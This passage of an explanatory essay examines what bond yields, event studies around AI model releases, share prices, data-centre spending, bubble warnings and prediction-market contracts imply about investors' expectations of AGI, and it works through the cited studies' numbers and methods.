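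Borrowing, their other suggestion, avoids the problem of worthless winnings because the borrower can spend the money before AGI arrives. A foundation with a large endowment doesn't need a lender, since it can spend its own money faster. Ordinary people have fewer options because they pay more than the government does to borrow, banks lend against income and property, not a belief in AGI, and repayments start long before AGI arrives. Someone who borrowed five years' salary because they expected AGI by 2030 would be in serious financial trouble if it came in 2045.

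These obstacles could plausibly keep yields a percentage point or two too low for years, but they are less convincing as an explanation for a much larger error. If most large investors thought a growth explosion was likely within ten years, they could act on that view without making risky bets by no longer buying long-term bonds, and yields would rise.

### How far should low rates change a forecast?

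Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. All the probabilities in this example are invented. Someone starts with a 40% probability that AGI will arrive within 20 years. They think that if AGI isn't coming, there is a 95% chance of seeing ordinary interest rates like today's. Let *a* be the chance of seeing ordinary rates even though AGI is coming. After seeing ordinary rates, their probability of AGI should be

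0.4*a* / (0.4*a* + 0.6 × 0.95).

If *a* is 70%, this is 0.28/0.85, or 33%. If *a* is 20%, it is 0.08/0.65, or 12%. The same yields lower the forecast slightly in the first case and by more than two thirds in the second.

The value of *a* depends on how strong the objections above are. For AGI to raise rates in advance, investors must expect it, their expectations must affect bond prices, and the effect on rates must be upward and large enough to notice. If each condition has a two-in-three chance of holding, given the ones before it, all three hold about 30% of the time, so *a* is about 70%. For *a* to be 20%, each condition would need a probability of about 93%, which seems too high given Maresca's 2026 model and the difficulty of betting on AGI.

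*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) draws a much stronger conclusion, citing a one-year real rate of 1.2% in May 2023 as "utterly at odds" with AGI in the next 20 years. In the example, interest rates alone could lower the probability of AGI from 40% to below 1% only if *a* were under about 1.4%. A one-year rate can't support such a large drop, since it mostly reflects the coming year. In Maresca's 2025 model without a race, a distant AGI would have little effect on it. The paper also cites a 30-year rate of 1.6%, which is more relevant.

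How much AGI would raise growth matters too. Halperin thinks today's interest rates show that investors don't strongly expect explosive growth soon, but he says it would be hard to tell from rates whether they expected growth of 5%. If AGI would raise growth only to 5%, *a* might be 90%, and ordinary rates would lower the forecast from 40% to 39%.

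## How do bond markets react when new AI models are released?

Deficits and monetary policy also affect the level of long-term interest rates, which can obscure investors' views about AI. Looking at changes in yields over the few weeks around an AI release avoids much of this problem, because government debt probably affects yields about as much three weeks after the release as three weeks before it.

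An event study compares price changes around chosen dates with changes at other times. One date is rarely enough to distinguish a response from unrelated movements. If a yield typically moves 6 basis points a day for unrelated reasons, it will typically move about 33 over 30 trading days (6 × √30), enough to hide a 10-basis-point response to a new model. Averaging across 30 releases reduces that noise to about 6 basis points, provided the 30-day windows don't overlap.

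The method detects only surprises. If investors had correctly guessed how good GPT-5 would be, its release shouldn't have moved yields, however strongly they believed in AGI. A change in yields is therefore evidence of how investors revised their beliefs, not of what they believed beforehand.

### Thirty release dates

Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 release dates, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. They chose releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI because those companies' models were most consistently near the top of the Chatbot Arena rankings. They measured yields over 15 or 30 trading days (about three or six weeks) on either side of each release. The windows start before the release because some outsiders see models before the public does.

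Many of these windows overlap, so a simple average would count the same days several times. Andrews and Farboodi instead fitted this regression:

Δ*y*ₜ = Σ_τ Σ_j *α*_j · 1[*t* = *τ* + *j*] + *ε*ₜ.

Here Δ*y*ₜ is the change in a yield on trading day *t*, *τ* runs over the release dates, and *j* runs over the days in the window, from −15 to 15 or −30 to 30. The bracketed term is 1 if day *t* is *j* trading days after release *τ*, and 0 otherwise. For example, 8 August 2025 was three trading days after the release of Claude Opus 4.1 and one after that of GPT-5. With the shorter window, the regression models that day's change as *α*₃ + *α*₁ plus noise. Adding up the *α*'s gives the total response to a typical release.

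They used two tests to check whether chance could produce the result. The permutation test repeats the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates, keeping the number of dates in each year the same. It assumes that release dates are as good as random within a year, which may be wrong if one company rushes out a model in response to another's. The time-shift test keeps the actual release dates and shifts the yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. It allows for clustered releases, but assumes that daily yield changes behave similarly throughout the period. It also needs a long period of later data, so it covers only the 22 dates up to early July 2025.

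On average, yields fell by more than ten basis points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks after a release. Andrews and Farboodi then grouped the releases by whether the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of the first general AI system moved earlier or later between 15 trading days before the release and 15 trading days after. It moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. The table gives *p*-values, corrected for testing many bonds at once. A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if yields had nothing to do with the releases.

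| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time-shift, 15 days | Time-shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with earlier AGI forecasts | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with later AGI forecasts | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence across all 30 releases is modest. The permutation *p*-value for the better of the two windows is 0.078 after doubling to correct for choosing between them. The result for the 17 releases with earlier forecasts remains significant after the same correction (*p* = 0.014).

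A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other don't prove that the groups differ. A more direct test is whether yields fell most where forecasts moved most. For ten-year TIPS in the 15-day window, the rank correlation between the two changes was 0.61, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In the 30-day window it was only 0.22, too small to distinguish from zero. The longer window includes more unrelated news, which could hide a real connection, but the effect of a lasting change in investors' beliefs should persist.

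Share prices showed no clear response. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly moved as they would around randomly chosen dates, whether AGI forecasts moved earlier or later. That is odd if the releases contained important news about AI, but Nvidia's share price is so volatile that the test could easily miss a moderate reaction.

### What would investors have to believe?

To translate the falls into beliefs, Andrews and Farboodi used forward rates, the interest rates that today's bond prices imply for future years. They looked at TIPS maturing 11 to 20 years ahead and assumed that AI's long-run effects begin after ten years. In the notation of the Ramsey rule, their model gives

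Δ*f*ₙ = Δ*g*/*σ* + Δ*q* − *n*Δ*V*/(2*σ*²),

where *f*ₙ is the average forward rate over the *n* years after the tenth, *g* is expected growth, and *V* is the variance of investors' beliefs about long-run growth. The new term *q* is the yearly chance of an extreme outcome that makes savings irrelevant, either extinction or an economy so rich that nobody lacks anything.

A change in expected growth or in *q* moves all the forward rates equally. A change in uncertainty moves them by different amounts at different maturities, because an error in the growth rate compounds over time. Around the average release, forward rates fell by 0.098 percentage points, almost uniformly across maturities, so greater uncertainty doesn't seem to explain the fall.

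If the whole fall came from the chance of an extreme outcome, the annual chance dropped by 0.098 percentage points, or about one in a thousand, for example from 1% to 0.9%. If it all came from growth, expected annual growth dropped by 0.049 percentage points, for example from 2% to 1.951%. After twenty years, the lower growth rate would leave people about 1% poorer than they would otherwise have been. The growth figure assumes a *σ* of 0.5 and would double with a *σ* of 1.

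The two explanations can also be combined, but a lower chance of an extreme outcome can't fully explain the price changes. Extinction would make ordinary Treasury bonds and TIPS equally worthless, so a change in its probability shouldn't affect the ratio of their prices. But ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to TIPS around the releases, most clearly at the longest maturities, so investors may also have expected lower inflation.

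These changes are small for one release but implausibly large when added up. Thirty releases would reduce expected growth by 1.47 points, so an investor who started out expecting 2% growth would end up expecting about 0.5%. Or they would reduce investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 2.93 points, so that estimate must have started at least that high. At 2.93% a year, the chance of an extreme outcome over 20 years is 45%. Expecting that yearly chance from the tenth year on would have added about 2 points to the 30-year real yield, which is more than the whole yield at the end of 2022.

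Investors could have revised their beliefs back up between releases, so the total may not reflect a lasting change. Andrews and Farboodi call the estimates surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible. The estimates are more useful for showing the size of the puzzle than for measuring what investors think.

### Why is the sign the opposite of the prediction?

The simple theory predicts that good news about AI will raise real interest rates. In MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, Andrews says he thought that if they found anything, it might be rising growth expectations, and he calls the fall in yields "very, very surprising". (The article also says that bond prices fell, but they rose.)

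Yields fell most when AGI forecasts moved earlier, which is evidence against the easiest explanation for the falls, that the new models disappointed investors. If investors had expected more from each model, its release would have made them less optimistic about growth and yields would have fallen, but the largest falls should have come when forecasts moved later.

Investors may instead have believed that AI was advancing faster and that this would hurt their own spending. Farboodi told MIT Sloan that they might fear job losses and greater inequality, but said she had no specific evidence for this. Unequal gains, extra saving by the rich or safer government debt could also lower yields, even if growth expectations rose.

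None of these accounts explains why yields didn't rise when forecasts moved later. Andrews and Farboodi offer a partial answer from a second Metaculus question, on whether AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040. The probability rose by an average of 1.3 points around the 17 releases where AGI forecasts moved earlier, and by 0.5 points around the other 13, so those 13 may have been mildly good news rather than bad. But the evidence for this is weak. The probability was already above 95% by late 2023 and could hardly rise further, and among the 13 releases it rose around three, fell around one and stayed flat around nine.

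### Open and closed models

All the flagship models in the 2026 study are closed, meaning that their developers don't release the weights (the numbers learned in training). *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added open-weight models from companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. Its sample has 24 closed and 23 open models, released between November 2022 and August 2025. The table shows the estimated change in Treasury yields, in basis points, from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after it.

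| Maturity | Closed models | Open-weight models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −9.8 | −4.5 | 5.3 |
| 5 years | −19.8 | +11.6 | 31.4 |
| 10 years | −19.5 | +12.8 | 32.3 |
| 30 years | −17.6 | +12.8 | 30.4 |

When Björkegren pooled all the models, the effect was close to zero. The rises around open releases have *p*-values of 0.06 to 0.13 for bonds of five years or more, so they are less certain than the falls around closed releases. The difference between open and closed releases is much clearer, with *p*-values below 0.01 at the same maturities.

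Björkegren calculated that the falls Andrews and Farboodi first reported would together have lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points over 2023 and 2024, when those yields averaged around 4.25%. The pooled result removes the difficulty of explaining such a large total fall, because the combined effect could be small if open releases pushed yields back up.

The opposite responses to open and closed model releases also make it harder to infer AGI expectations from these yields. Open and closed models use similar technology, so an advance in either should move expectations of AGI in the same direction. Open models usually trail the best closed ones and so may reveal less about the frontier, which would explain a weaker response but not an opposite one.

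Open models might raise yields for a reason unrelated to AGI. Any company can download and adapt them, so their release could lead more companies to borrow and invest. Expected inflation also seems to explain some of the change in yields, since it rose around open releases and fell around closed ones. 30-year TIPS responded only about half to three quarters as much as ordinary bonds, so the real interest rate, which matters most for the argument about AGI, moved less than the table suggests.

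Björkegren also divided the releases by model quality, distance from the frontier, change in AGI forecasts and, for open models, whether the developer was Chinese. None of these mattered much. Andrews and Farboodi found that AGI forecasts were important, which seems to conflict with this result. Both could be right if good news lowers yields when the model is closed and raises them when it is open. Björkegren's estimates weakly support this but are extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, yields still fell around releases that came with earlier AGI forecasts, but the falls were less significant.

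Splitting the same data in several ways makes it easier to find a difference by chance. A *p*-value below 0.01 would still be significant at the 5% level after correcting for five attempts, but barely. Björkegren also reports that his 95% confidence intervals are slightly too narrow, covering the true value about 91% to 92% of the time in tests with random dates.

### Crowded windows and early falls

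Sixteen of the 30 release dates in Andrews and Farboodi are in 2025. Each window covers 61 trading days (30 on each side plus the release day), so the 16 windows add up to 976 days, but a year has only about 250 trading days. An average trading day in 2025 was therefore in nearly four windows. Five releases came between 30 January and 27 February. If yields fell that month for an unrelated reason, all five would appear to support the finding.

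The regression can separate overlapping responses only if every release has the same effect and the effects add together. Those are strong assumptions when the list includes both GPT-5 and the much smaller step from Grok 4 to Grok 4.1. Andrews and Farboodi accept that the solution is imperfect but think it is better than ignoring the overlap.

Another problem is that the falls begin 10 to 15 trading days before the release, when most investors haven't seen the model. Early access could explain some of this. METR received a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did, and the British and American AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in advance. Rumours may spread even earlier. But the further ahead of the release a fall starts, the more likely it is that something else caused it.

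The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March 2023 sent investors into safe bonds four days before GPT-4 and Claude 1 came out. Andrews and Farboodi show that their result does not depend on any single date. When they dropped two or three dates, yields still fell around the releases with earlier forecasts, but dropping some combinations made the falls statistically insignificant. The falls also appear separately in 2025 and in each of the two earlier periods, though the estimates are less precise.

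They tried to account for other news by adding measures of economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of news coverage to the regression, and the falls remained significant for long-term bonds. In case AI companies time their launches around other events, they also drew their random dates from Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences, economic data releases or Treasury auctions. The result again held for long-term bonds. This second check is weaker for the lists with fewer than 30 dates, because there the test could only shuffle which dates counted as good or bad news.

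There is little independent evidence, but Christensen and Rudebusch looked at much shorter windows around AI releases and found a slight fall in the natural rate, which is consistent with this result.

### How the finding changed between versions

The first version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), covered 15 release dates in 2023 and 2024 and reported average changes. Two months later, they switched to medians, which are less sensitive to extreme cases. The 2026 version added the regression and the longer list. The *p*-values in this table are for the 15-day window and are not corrected for testing many bonds.

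| | July 2025 | September 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release dates | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Companies | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| *p*-value, 10-year Treasury | 0.032 | 0.150 | below 0.005 |
| *p*-value, 30-year Treasury | 0.025 | 0.038 | 0.01 |
| Implied fall in yearly chance of an extreme outcome | 0.132 points | 0.208 points | 0.098 points |

Yields fell in every version of the analysis, which supports the finding, but its strength depends more on the method. Using medians instead of means for the same 15 dates made the ten-year result statistically insignificant.

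The choice of dates also leaves room for judgement. Between the 2025 and 2026 versions, the date for Grok 1.5 moved from 28 March to 15 May 2024, and the date for Gemini 2.0 moved from December 2024 to January 2025, when Google released the Flash version. OpenAI's o1 moved from December 2024 back to its preview in September. Each choice is defensible, since companies often announce a model weeks before most people can use it. But each date moved by more than the 15-day window, so the study now covers entirely different days for those models. The 2026 version also drops DeepSeek, whose models are open-weight, from the main list. Andrews and Farboodi originally left out 2025 because of that year's tariffs and other policy changes, but more than half of the current dates are from 2025.

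The 2025 versions also reported that yield changes around releases were ordinary in size but mostly downward, a result the main tables no longer include. Andrews and Farboodi had expected unusually large changes in both directions, because some models would impress investors and others would disappoint them. Suppose yields normally rise or fall 20 basis points over such a window, with equal probability. If they fell in 12 of 15 windows and rose in three, the average would be a fall of 12 basis points without a single unusual move. At least 12 falls in 15 would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, but unrelated events that coincided with several releases could also produce that pattern.

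Models released since December 2025 allow a cleaner test, because researchers could fix the list of companies, the rule for choosing dates and the length of the window before looking at the yields. If the effect is real, yields should fall again around closed releases that bring AGI forecasts forward and, based on Björkegren's result, rise around open ones.

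## What do share prices and AI investment say about AGI?

Share prices showed no clear response to the AI releases that seemed to move bond yields, but over longer periods AI has obviously affected the stock market. AI-related companies accounted for about 80% of the US market's gains in 2025 up to mid-October, according to The Irish Times' *Stock market ‘concentration risk’ now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns* (2025). The largest technology companies are also spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. Many people with money at stake clearly expect a lot from AI, but it is hard to work out how much, or whether they expect AGI.

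### Growth and risk in one price

The Gordon formula is a shortcut for valuing a share whose dividends grow at a constant rate *g* forever:

*P* = *D*/(*r* − *g*), or *g* = *r* − *D*/*P*.

Here *P* is the share price, *D* is the yearly dividend, and *r* is the return investors require, which is the interest rate on safe bonds plus a premium for risk. Anyone can look up the price and the dividend, but the required return is an estimate.

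*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) applies the formula to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. In May 2026 the index cost about 94 times its yearly dividends, so *D*/*P* was 1.06%. The paper adds a risk premium of 5% to the 30-year TIPS yield of 2.7% and rounds the total up to 8%. Subtracting 1.06% gives dividend growth of about 7% a year after inflation, more than twice the usual growth rate of the American economy.

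That figure depends almost entirely on the required return. The table repeats the calculation for lower values.

| Required return | Risk premium | Implied dividend growth |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 5.3% | 6.9% |
| 7% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| 6% | 3.3% | 4.9% |
| 4% | 1.3% | 2.9% |

A share price alone can't show whether investors expect an AI boom but want a large reward for risk, or expect ordinary growth and hardly worry about risk, because both groups would pay the same price.

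The same share price can also fit either a short boom or a long one. If investors require an 8% return, dividends per share that grow 15% a year for about 17 years and 3% a year after that would justify roughly the same price as dividends that grow 7% a year forever. Companies also buy back their own shares, which spreads later dividends over fewer shares. If companies bought back 2% of their shares each year, about two percentage points of the 7% growth would come from buybacks rather than growing profits.

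The calculation also treats growth and the required return as independent, but under the Ramsey rule faster growth raises the interest rate. Suppose dividends grow as fast as consumption. Putting *r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ* into the Gordon formula gives

*D*/*P* = *ρ* + *g*(1/*σ* − 1).

If *σ* is 1, the last term disappears and growth has no effect on the price relative to dividends. With a *ρ* of 3%, raising growth from 2% to 4% would double share prices if *σ* is 2, but lower them by 29% if *σ* is 0.5. *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, reverses the condition, saying that prices fall when *σ* is above 1. This seems to be a slip, because the paper also correctly concludes that good news about growth would make share prices fall strongly if *σ* were 0.1.

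Wachter and Wachter set *σ* to 1 when they estimate how AI would affect interest rates. There, a claim on all of the economy's consumption costs 49.5 times yearly consumption in every scenario, with or without an AI boom. A high market price would then not be evidence of growth, which is hard to reconcile with the 7% estimate. They avoid this conflict elsewhere in the paper by assuming that global investors supply money at a fixed required return.

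### Who would keep the profits?

The possibility of human extinction makes share prices even harder to interpret. If there is a yearly chance *q* that AI kills everyone and makes shares worthless, the formula becomes *P* = *D*/(*r* + *q* − *g*). News that raised both expected growth and the yearly chance of extinction by one percentage point would leave the price unchanged, though each change would raise bond yields.

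Even if AI is safe and extremely capable, its owners may not earn much from it. Suppose an AI system can do a $100 piece of legal work at a cost of $10. A company with the only such system might charge $90 and keep $80. If five companies each have a system just as capable as that one, competition could push the price close to $10, and customers would get nearly all of the benefit.

Chow and colleagues also point out that governments might nationalize a company that developed transformative AI, and that companies might promise to give away profits above some limit. At the time, OpenAI capped its investors' returns. An investor who took these possibilities seriously could be confident that AGI was coming and still not pay much for AI shares.

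The company that develops AGI may not be on the stock market either. OpenAI was privately owned when Chow and colleagues wrote, so they argued that a share index could fail to reflect even an imminent breakthrough there. The index would probably reflect part of it, since listed companies such as Microsoft own stakes in the leading laboratories and others sell them chips. But the breakthrough could also hurt the laboratory's listed competitors.

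One commenter on their post suggested comparing AI shares with other shares, because a change in interest rates affects both. This would remove only part of the effect, because a company that expects most of its profits in the 2040s loses more value when interest rates rise than one that earns steady profits today. Another commenter noted that nobody knows what AI companies would be worth if investors thought AGI was impossible, so there is no baseline. Nvidia shares could be expensive because investors expect AGI, or because they expect strong chip sales for ordinary chatbots and coding tools.

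### What does the spending imply?

Investment in data centres is more direct evidence of what managers expect, because their companies lose money if customers don't turn up. Wachter and Wachter added up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| Year | Capital spending |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion |
| 2023 | $150 billion |
| 2024 | $226 billion |
| 2025 | $381 billion |
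| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion |

They then asked how much more productive AI would have to become to justify this spending. In their model, a company whose technology becomes twice as productive wants twice as much equipment. They assume that a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, so the $155 billion spent in 2022 would have maintained a stock worth $620 billion. Spending from 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion. It has to cover both the extra equipment and the replacement of what wears out, which gives a productivity gain of

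(2,452/620 + 1 − 0.25)/(1 + 3 × 0.25) = 2.69.

Managers are therefore behaving as if AI had made the sector about 2.7 times as productive. If they expect to do better than break even, they must believe the gain is larger.

About three quarters of the $2,452 billion is a forecast or an estimate, and none of the five companies has published a spending plan for 2027. The implied gain would fall from 2.7 to 2.4 if spending stayed at its 2026 level in 2027, or to 2.3 if a sixth of the equipment wore out each year instead of a quarter. But 2.7 could also be too low, because some of the 2022 spending went on warehouses and ordinary computing. If only half of the 2022 spending was for AI and the other half continued unchanged, the implied gain would be 4.4. Spending on this scale seems to require a large gain, but its exact size is uncertain.

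A large gain in one sector doesn't necessarily cause explosive growth in the whole economy. Wachter and Wachter estimate that AI produced 3.1% of output before the boom, so multiplying AI's output by 2.7 adds only about 5% to GDP. To get larger effects, they assume a 50% chance of another gain of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030.

| Further gains | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
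|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5.4 points | 8.0% |
| One | 50% | 19.7 points | 19.0% |
| Two | 25% | 58.2 points | 38.7% |

(The paper's introduction gives about 40 points for the last case, but the abstract and the detailed results give 58.)

Only the first row follows from the spending data. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% probability because it represents maximum uncertainty, citing the wide disagreement among AI forecasters. The range from 5 to 58 points therefore depends partly on the kind of forecast that investment data might be used to check. Even the highest figure, from their "singularity" scenario, is equivalent to 6.8% a year over seven years on top of ordinary growth. That would be extraordinary, but it is far below the 30% that Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI.

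The model can also explain the spending without AGI. Managers could justify it if they expected a large market for coding agents and similar tools, even ones that never matched people at most intellectual work.

### Could the managers be wrong?

Wachter and Wachter stress that managers seem to believe in the 2.7-fold gain, but that no one has measured it. They write that the boom is "in investment data, but not yet in productivity data". Telecom companies made a similar bet in the late 1990s, when they laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed. Their investment peaked at about 1.5% of American GDP, while the five technology companies' investment is forecast to reach 2.4% in 2026.

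Competition can lead to overinvestment even if nobody is wrong about the technology. If five companies each build enough data centres to serve half of the market, together they will have two and a half times the capacity the market needs. Wachter and Wachter tried to address this by calculating the gain for each company separately. The gains range from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so even the lowest is large. But this doesn't fully answer the objection, because they assume in their model that all of a company's expansion comes from better technology. A company that expected to take half of its rivals' customers would also want more equipment, even if its technology stayed the same.

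In slides from May 2026, Wachter and Wachter add that the industry may have chosen the wrong technology, for instance if larger models stop getting much better. They conclude that if managers are too optimistic, the 2.7-fold gain is an upper limit on the true gain. Managers might instead invest too little out of caution, or hold back capacity to keep prices high if their company has little competition.

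### AI shares as insurance

High prices for AI shares might reflect fear as well as optimism, if people buy them as insurance against losing their income to AI. Such buyers might accept a poor average return, as people do when they buy fire insurance.

Chen quantified this idea in his largely AI-written paper. He assumed a 1% chance each year of a "singularity" that raises the economy's total consumption by 50% but halves the share that goes to ordinary households. Their consumption then falls by 25%, since half of 1.5 is 0.75. With the model's assumed risk aversion, an extra dollar becomes about 3.2 times as valuable to them. Dividends from AI shares also rise to 3.2 times their previous level, while dividends from other shares rise to 1.2 times.

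In this example, AI shares cost 26.5 times their dividends and other shares cost 13.3 times. Part of the gap comes from AI shares' higher dividends. Solving the model again with an extra dollar worth the same after the singularity as before lowers the ratios to about 11.8 and 9.7, so most of the original gap comes from the value of AI shares as insurance.

The premium on AI shares shrinks if a singularity might kill everyone. If a singularity has a 20% chance of causing extinction, AI shares cost 20.5 times their dividends and other shares cost 12.0 times. The premium nearly disappears if singularities are very unlikely. With a yearly chance of 0.1% and no risk of extinction, the ratios are 10.4 and 9.8.

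Chen and the Wachters reach opposite conclusions about risk because they make different assumptions about who benefits from AI. In the Wachters' model, everyone gets richer in a boom, so shares pay off when people need money least. Investors therefore want a higher return, which lowers the price of shares. Chen's households get poorer in a boom, so they accept a lower return on AI shares. The same high price could mean that investors expect AI to make everyone rich, or that they see a small chance it will make them poor.

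### Good news that lowered prices

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value. A week earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests and seemed to have needed much less computing power to build. R1 was good news about AI capability because it suggested that strong models were easier to make than people had thought, but it was bad news for Nvidia if customers would now need fewer of its chips.

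Cheaper AI can also increase the demand for chips by making more uses worthwhile. The five companies in the Wachters' data raised their capital spending by 69% in 2025, so the feared collapse in demand did not happen, at least that year. Someone who treated Nvidia's share price as a measure of progress toward AGI would have concluded that AGI was further away, when the technical news suggested the opposite.

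Shares in established software and IT service companies fell in February 2026 because investors worried that AI would replace what those companies sold. One trigger was Anthropic's claim that its coding agent could help modernize programs written in COBOL, an old programming language that many banks still rely on. IBM, which earns money from the computers that run such programs, had its steepest one-day fall since 2000, according to a Reuters headline cited in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026).

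Gong studied the share prices of 31 companies from 23 to 25 February. Shares in eight companies that sell or maintain older systems fell by an average of 6.4% relative to seven large software and cloud companies, with nearly all of the fall on the first day. Shares in 16 banks, insurers and payment companies fell by 2.6%, which is odd because cheaper modernization should help companies that use old systems.

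This small study covers only a few days, and the pattern didn't last. When Anthropic published a report on AI and jobs on 5 March, the service companies' shares barely moved, while the financial companies' shares fell by 3.1%. The comparison group includes Adobe and Salesforce, whose products AI might replace too, so the method would miss any fall they shared with the other companies.

The February falls in share prices are hard to explain as disappointment with AI, because they followed a claim that it could do more. A broad index of chip makers, software companies and banks combines companies that gain from an advance in AI with companies that lose from it, so it could stay flat even while investors completely changed their minds about AI.

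### Is there an AI bubble?

A bubble exists when prices are much higher than any reasonable forecast of profits justifies. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has become more worried about AI over the past year, although it describes a correction as a risk, not a forecast. In October 2025 it estimated that shares were about 10% overvalued, compared with 20% before the dot-com crash of 2000, according to Portfolio's *Vészjósló figyelmeztetés* (2025). Seven companies made up 33% of the S&P 500, a higher concentration than in the dot-com period.

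An estimate of 10% is hard to defend. At the S&P 500's price in May 2026, changing expected growth or the required return by only about a tenth of a percentage point would move the Gordon value by 10%, and nobody can forecast either number that accurately.

By October 2026 the IMF's concern had shifted to debt. The largest cloud companies now issue 10% of the world's new investment-grade bonds (those with a low risk of default), up from less than 1% in 2024, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. A year earlier, the IMF's chief economist at the time said that companies were financing the boom mainly with their own capital, so a fall in share prices need not spread through the financial system. The growth in borrowing makes that reassurance much weaker. In July 2026 the Bank of England had already drawn attention to the companies'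 growing bond sales and to borrowing by investors, according to Realtid's *IMF: Belånad AI-boom hotar världens marknader*.

The IMF also warns about circular deals. A cloud company might invest $10 billion in an AI laboratory that then spends the money on the cloud company's services, so the cloud company's revenue rises by money it supplied itself. The IMF counted 14 deals since 2023 in which investors, mainly large cloud companies, put about $300 billion of equity into financially weaker AI companies. The deals also involved $650 billion of debt. In return, the investors received promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. Much of that revenue may never arrive if the AI companies can't find enough paying customers.

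The case against a bubble is that the main AI companies are making money, whereas many dot-com companies had no profits. *IWF sieht drei Hauptrisiken für Finanzstabilität* (Bentzien, 2026) reports the IMF's view that these profits have so far eased the pressure on share prices. AI investment is also supporting the wider economy, and the IMF says it has helped to offset the effects of war in the Middle East and high energy prices (The Irish Times, *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy*, 2026). But some of the AI companies' profits depend on the investment boom itself. Nvidia's customers are spending heavily on data centres, and if they stopped, its profits would fall even if its chips were as useful as before.

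Current profits make the dot-com comparison less convincing, but a fall in prices has become more dangerous as debt has risen. Neither fact shows whether today's prices are reasonable, because that depends on profits many years from now.

### What would a crash tell us about AI?

A crash would be only weak evidence that AI had stopped improving, because share prices could collapse for many other reasons. If the required return in the Wachters' example rose from 8% to 9% and expected growth stayed the same, the S&P 500 would lose almost half its value. The IMF also lists a jump in government bond yields, driven by inflation and public debt, among the main risks to markets.

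Borrowing can also turn a small fall in share prices into a large one. In July 2026 the hedge fund Situational Awareness lost money on concentrated AI investments bought with borrowed money. Its lenders demanded more cash, and it had to sell. Sales like these push prices down even if nobody involved has become less confident about AI.

Better technology could cause a crash as well. The IMF sees growing evidence that AI capabilities may need less investment than companies have planned. That could make many data centres unprofitable while making powerful AI cheaper, as investors feared after DeepSeek's release. The IMF also sees growing evidence that the economic gains from AI may be smaller than expected. A fall in share prices for that reason would be more relevant to AGI, although slow adoption by companies could limit the gains even if the models are capable.

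Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a crash in the next two years is 60% if AI progress stalls and 30% if it continues. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance of a stall should raise that to 33% after a crash (0.12/0.36), which still leaves continued progress twice as likely as a stall.

The reasons for the crash would be more informative. If customers cancelled subscriptions because AI agents kept making expensive mistakes, that would be evidence against the systems' usefulness. But if usage kept growing while competition drove down the price of AI services, investors could lose a lot of money even though the technology worked.

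American railways show how different the two questions can be. The network reached 254,000 miles in 1916, and railway companies or their successors later abandoned about 63% of it. The Wachters point out that the abandonment came decades after the construction boom, mainly because of cars and motorways, and that income per person nearly tripled during the railway era.

A crash might matter more as a cause of slower progress than as evidence of it. AI companies need investors' money to buy chips and train larger models, and the IMF warns that a reassessment of AI's prospects could sharply reduce investment. Progress could then slow even if the research was going well.

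## Whose expectations do markets and forecasting platforms record?

A market price combines traders' beliefs in proportion to the money behind them. Suppose 100 people can bet on whether AGI will arrive by 2035. Ninety-nine of them have $100 each and think the chance is 10%. The other has $100,000 and thinks it is 60%. If they all bet by the Kelly rule, which maximizes the long-run growth of a bettor's money, the price settles at the average belief weighted by wealth:

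(9,900 × 0.10 + 100,000 × 0.60)/109,900 = 0.555.

The price implies a chance of about 55%, but a survey of the group would give an average estimate of 10.5%.

Weighting by money can make a price more accurate. Traders who are often wrong about elections lose money, so they have less influence on the price in the next election. This works poorly for AGI because so few AGI bets have been settled. Most of the money on these platforms is also bet on other topics, so a trader with a lot to bet on AGI may have earned it by predicting sports results. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, sports make up 81% of monthly trading on Kalshi and 37% on Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets.

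### Contracts on an announcement

The main AGI contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket depend on what companies announce rather than what their systems can do. Kalshi's broadest contract pays $1 if any company officially announces that it has achieved AGI. Solflare's copy of the listing from early June 2026, *When will any company achieve AGI?*, gives prices of 64 cents for an announcement before 2029, 71 cents before 2030 and 73 cents before 2031.

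Kalshi's rules require a company to state explicitly that it has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI, but they don't require anyone to test the system. "AGI-like" and "near-AGI" don't count. Kalshi checks the announcement against company statements, filings with the US financial regulator and about twenty news organizations. At least two of the listed business news sources must have covered the company's finances or profile, so a newly registered company can't qualify just by announcing AGI.

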